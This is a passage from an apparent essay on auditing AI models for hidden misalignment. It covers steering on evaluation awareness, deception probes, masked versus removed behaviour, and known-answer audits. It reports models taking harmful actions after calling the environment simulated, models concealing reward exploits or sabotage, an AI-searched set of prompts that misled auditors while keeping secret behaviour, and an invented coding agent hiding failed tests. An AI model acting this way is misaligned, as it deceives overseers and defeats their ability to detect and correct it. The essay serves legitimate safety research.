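In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Suppressing the representation of being tested made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse, but it might make these newer models behave better, because they could no longer excuse the action as simulated. An auditor should therefore try both strengthening and suppressing the representation, and should treat "this is a test" and "nothing here is real" as separate beliefs that may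 need separate steering directions.

### Finding withheld knowledge

An intervention gives its best evidence of hidden knowledge when it turns wrong answers into right ones, as steering did in Panfilov and colleagues' tests on harmful arithmetic problems. A steered confession would be much weaker evidence when the answer can't be checked, such as whether the model has an undisclosed aim, because steering can also make a model say false things.

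Detection takes less effort than steering, so an auditor would probably start there. On the same arithmetic problems, Panfilov and colleagues compared their probe with GPT-5, which read each model's reasoning and answer. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of deceptions caught. Both scored 96% on QwQ-32B, but across eight models the probe averaged only 49% and GPT-5 47%. On the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the probe scored 8%. These probe scores come from the best layer for each model, whereas an auditor would have to choose a layer before knowing which responses were deceptive.

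Even a good probe can raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. The QwQ-32B probe flagged every reply in a set of feigned harmful answers and 2.5% of replies to ordinary instructions. If these rates hold and one reply in a thousand is deceptive, then in a million replies the probe would catch all 1,000 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 25,000 others. Only about 4% of its alarms would be right. Rerunning the flagged replies with the direction reduced could help sort them if the answers can be checked. The prompt also asked for the feigned answers, so the probe may do less well on unprompted deception.

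Developers have sometimes drawn firmer conclusions from reading activations than the evidence allows. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes episodes of reckless behaviour during which features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, and concludes that the model was aware its actions were deceptive. But active features show only that something related to concealment could be read from the activations, and DeLeeuw and colleagues had found that adjusting features with such labels did not stop a model from lying. Suppressing the features during a replay and checking whether the model still concealed its actions would test their role directly.

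### Telling removal from masking

Pandey found that error-sensitive heads persisted after training. An auditor can't infer from surviving components that a bad behaviour survives, because the same component might serve the bad behaviour, the good one or both.

To test whether training masked a habit rather than removing it, a researcher could copy an activation from the model before training into the model after it, assuming that both represent things in similar ways. Suppose a model agreed with 40% of false claims before training and 5% afterwards, and the copied activation raises the rate to 35%. That increase would suggest a masked habit, unless the same activation also raises agreement from 5% to 34% in a sister model that never had the habit, which would show that it can create agreement without reviving anything. The sister model is therefore a more important control here than a random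 direction.

If no intervention revives the behaviour, training is more likely to have removed it, but the researcher may not have tested the conditions that trigger it. The model might still show the behaviour only after a rare phrase, in another language or late in a long task. Testing varied prompts and training the model some more may reveal behaviour that a single patch misses.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, centres its criticism of current alignment assessments on the same problem. An assessment that finds no misalignment is reassuring only if it would reliably have detected any that existed. For that, the model must be unable to evade detection, and its training must not have left misaligned behaviour in place while making it hard to detect.

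A calculation shows how much depends on this. Assume a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and an assessment that never flags a safe model. If the assessment catches 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to

0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

If it catches only 20% of them, a pass lowers the chance from 10% to 8.2%. The two assessments could produce identical reports.

### Audits where the answer is known

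Researchers can measure how often audits succeed by training a problem into a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its replies, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams looked for this objective without being told what it was. Three found it by combining SAE features with searches of the training data and tests of behaviour. The fourth team, which had no access to the weights or training data, failed. The exercise supports giving auditors more access, but it does not isolate the value of intervening on activations, because the successful teams had several other tools.

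In January 2026, Anthropic tested its pre-release audits on models trained to sabotage the company overtly, and reported that the audits can catch such models (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A model that hides its sabotage would be harder to catch, and Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident.

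*Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, February 2026) provides the most direct evidence that an audit can mislead. The study used two models trained to keep a secret. One behaved as if its user were of a particular gender and denied knowing it, and the other followed encoded instructions without revealing them. Language models acting as auditors had to guess each secret. Some worked from what the model wrote, while others received descriptions of its active SAE features or the words closest to its activations.

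Claude Opus 4.5 then searched for system prompts that would mislead the auditor while preserving the secret behaviour, with up to 100 attempts per search. The prompts reduced the auditors' accuracy in all six combinations of model and method. In five of the six, the auditors remained about as confident as before. The secret behaviour weakened moderately in most cases but largely survived.

An auditor who becomes less certain will probably keep looking, but one who is confident and wrong may stop. Daniels and colleagues call the result the first documented case of strategic deception aimed at activations. They also tried an automated defence for methods that rely on the model's written output. It searched for prompts that made the auditor more confident, and uncovered the models' secrets only when they had no deceptive prompt.

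The test was harsher than an ordinary audit in some respects. The search used repeated feedback from the method it was meant to fool, which a deployed model would usually lack. Each audit also used only one method, while a real auditor could compare several and look for contradictions. The test covered only two models, and each method that read activations was tested on just one of them.

None of the methods intervened on activations, and doing so could have exposed some of the wrong guesses. If a feature appears to reveal the secret, the auditor can suppress it and see whether the secret behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the auditor has reason to doubt the guess but not proof that it is wrong, since a backup mechanism might preserve the behaviour, and a capable model could perhaps learn to defeat this test too.

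### How much institutions rely on the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. The report bases this claim on the alignment assessment, experience with previous models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models. Interventions on activations are only one part of an alignment assessment. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes its interpretability work, which included SAE features, as experimenting with practical tools for investigating behaviour. The risk report also lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

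Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an independent evaluation group. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

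Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They did not rerun the experiments, so they judged the strength of the written argument.

An argument that relies on limited capabilities weakens as models improve. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Claude Mythos 5.2's greater capabilities weakened the claim based on the alignment assessment. Anthropic kept its overall conclusion because it considered the other support more than sufficient. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low, but worried that repeatedly making small revisions to an old argument could keep it in use after it had stopped being credible.

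Some interpretability researchers now put practical usefulness ahead of complete explanations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that the Google DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for safety problems in today's models. Success on such a task is useful evidence about a method only while the task resembles the problem it stands for.

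Intervention evidence is worth using alongside other methods because they can fail for different reasons. Anthropic's newer offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A test on activations need not rely on the model's stated reasoning. If two methods each miss 30% of dangerous models and their failures are independent, together they miss 9%.

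If two methods each miss 30% of cases and fail on the same ones, they still miss 30% together, and the second method adds only confidence. This possibility is hard to dismiss because system prompts in the stress test misled both methods that read text and methods that read activations. Intervention results are especially easy to trust because they appear to show a cause. But if suppressing evaluation awareness changes nothing, the model may be aligned, the edit may have been too weak, or it may have targeted the wrong direction. The better the auditor has ruled out the last two explanations, the more weight the result deserves. Interventions are more useful for discovering a problem than for certifying that none exists, since one well-controlled rise in misbehaviour can refute a clean score, while a null result covers only the routes tested.

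### A worked audit claim

A reader can't check an auditor's report that a coding agent "does not behave worse when it thinks nobody is testing it". The invented example below gives the detail a reader would need to check such a claim.

| What to ask for | What the auditor reports |
|---|---|
| Site | Residual stream at layer 30, at every token after the task description, chosen on separate development tasks |
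| Prompts | 500 tests and 500 real tasks, matched for subject, length and opportunity to do harm |
| Natural range | The amount of the direction averages 7 on tests and 2 on real tasks, where it nearly always lies between 0 and 4; the edit sets it to 2 |
| Check that the edit worked | When asked, the model calls the task a test in 8% of runs, down from 60% |
| Controls | Equally large edits along ten directions that separate kinds of ordinary task; scores on unrelated coding problems; an edit that raises the amount to 7 on real tasks |
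| Known positive | In a model trained to hide failures when it sees no sign of a test, the same edit raises hidden failures from 3% to 41% |
| Held-out tests | 400 tasks of kinds not used to find the direction or site, with the number fixed in advance and a rule that compares the agent's report with the test log |

On the held-out tasks, the agent hides a failed test in 8 of 400 runs without an edit, 10 of 400 with the control edits and 12 of 400 with the main edit. The difference between the main edit and the controls is 0.5 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent, its 95% confidence interval is approximately

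0.5 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.03 × 0.97/400 + 0.025 × 0.975/400) = 0.5 ± 2.3

which runs from −1.8 to 2.8 points. The known positive matters most to the interpretation, because it shows that the edit can expose this kind of concealment when it exists. Installation, removal and rescue tests could add evidence about whether the agent normally uses the direction.

The auditor could then claim that, on coding tasks like these, lowering this sign of a test to its everyday level raises the rate of hidden failures by at most about 2.8 percentage points more than an equally large control edit does. The agent might still recognise tests in some other way, or behave differently on tasks that last for days. Even under the tested conditions, there could be up to about 280 more hidden failures per 10,000 tasks, and whoever approves the release has to decide whether that is acceptable.
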